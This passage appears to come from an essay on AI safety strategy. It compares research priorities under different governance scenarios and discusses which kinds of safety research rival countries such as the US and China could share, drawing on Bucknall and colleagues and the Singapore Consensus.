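Google DeepMind's approach relies on AI abilities not jumping suddenly when developers add a little more computing power or research effort. It allows for very fast progress in calendar time, but leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work. Under fragmented rules there may be no time for that work, so although the approach doesn't depend on a treaty, it isn't robust to every speed of progress.

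*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticises the plan for requiring at least eight conditions to all hold. If each had a 90% chance and they were independent, the plan would succeed only 43% of the time. Adding a second, independent route with the same odds would raise the chance that at least one works to 68%. This supports funding agendas that fail for different reasons, even if some look less promising.

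By contrast, the AI Futures Project notes that many proposals on its research list matter only if something like its plan has already slowed AI greatly. One is to work out how to spend $100 trillion in the mid-2030s on defences against threats such as engineered diseases. Another is to find training methods that work only with very large amounts of computing power, which would help companies inside the agreement but not a hidden project. These proposals are close to agenda X in the example above. Other items on the list would be useful much sooner, including research on what governments could do now to make hidden projects harder.

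MIRI gives priority to a halt and, according to the 2026 essay, has moved its entire strategy towards communications. This makes sense if, as MIRI argues, current methods are unlikely to align superintelligence. Agenda Y would then be worth nothing without an agreement, however quickly it was ready. If neither agenda had any value outside unified rules, X would be the better choice however likely those rules were, and making an agreement more likely could matter more than either agenda. Much of the dispute about research priorities is therefore about whether quick methods work at all.

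### What rivals can safely share

Research that depends on adoption is more likely to keep its value if rival countries can share it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival catch up with the other, reveal secrets about other technology, or give someone an opportunity for sabotage. They assess four research areas against these risks and judge verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

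| Area | Why rivals might share it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | It can confirm a claim without revealing much else | A hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance |
| Protocols, such as safety procedures and incident definitions | They mostly write down what both sides know | Governments may push standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure, such as testing software and shared computers | It makes results easier to compare | Somebody could misuse the computers or tamper with the software |
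| Evaluations | Countries can build on each other's results | Methods for drawing out a model's best performance could also improve a rival's models |

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war. Bucknall and colleagues also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI inspection could similarly show how much computing power a company used without revealing what it had trained.

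Sabotage is harder to rule out. If American and Chinese engineers built a verification device together, either side could try to hide a back door in it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying people to find flaws, which would make a back door more likely to be found.

Researchers from rival countries already agree on much of the research agenda. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) set out joint priorities for assessing risks and building trustworthy systems. The 2026 edition had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They took part as individuals, so the text doesn't bind their employers or governments.

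The 2026 Singapore Consensus says companies and countries can often share safety research at little competitive cost, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. Its examples include some verification methods, risk management standards, and thresholds for unacceptable danger. It also lists risk evaluations, but Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious about sharing those. Both views are reasonable because evaluations differ in how much they reveal. A test for biased answers reveals little, whereas a realistic test of attacks on a power grid might show a rival where the grid is weak.

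Work on agent foundations should be fairly safe to share, because it rarely makes today's models more capable or involves secret data. Automated alignment research would be among the riskiest to share, since a system that can run safety experiments can probably run capability experiments too. Interpretability and scalable oversight fall in between. Both can improve products, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, so a leading country may hesitate to share its best methods.

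Shared safety techniques also have to be easy to adopt. The 2026 essay proposes a common library of ready-made techniques that Chinese companies or France's Mistral could add to their models with little effort. According to the essay, more than a year after researchers published an effective way to filter harmful requests and answers, each company still had to build its own version. The library could save a small safety team months of work, and it would make adoption easier even if no government changed its rules.

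In models of AI races, rivals may respond to safer technology by deploying more dangerous systems. Verification research is less likely to cause this problem than other alignment research, because it helps rivals check each other's restraint without making a risky system safer to release.
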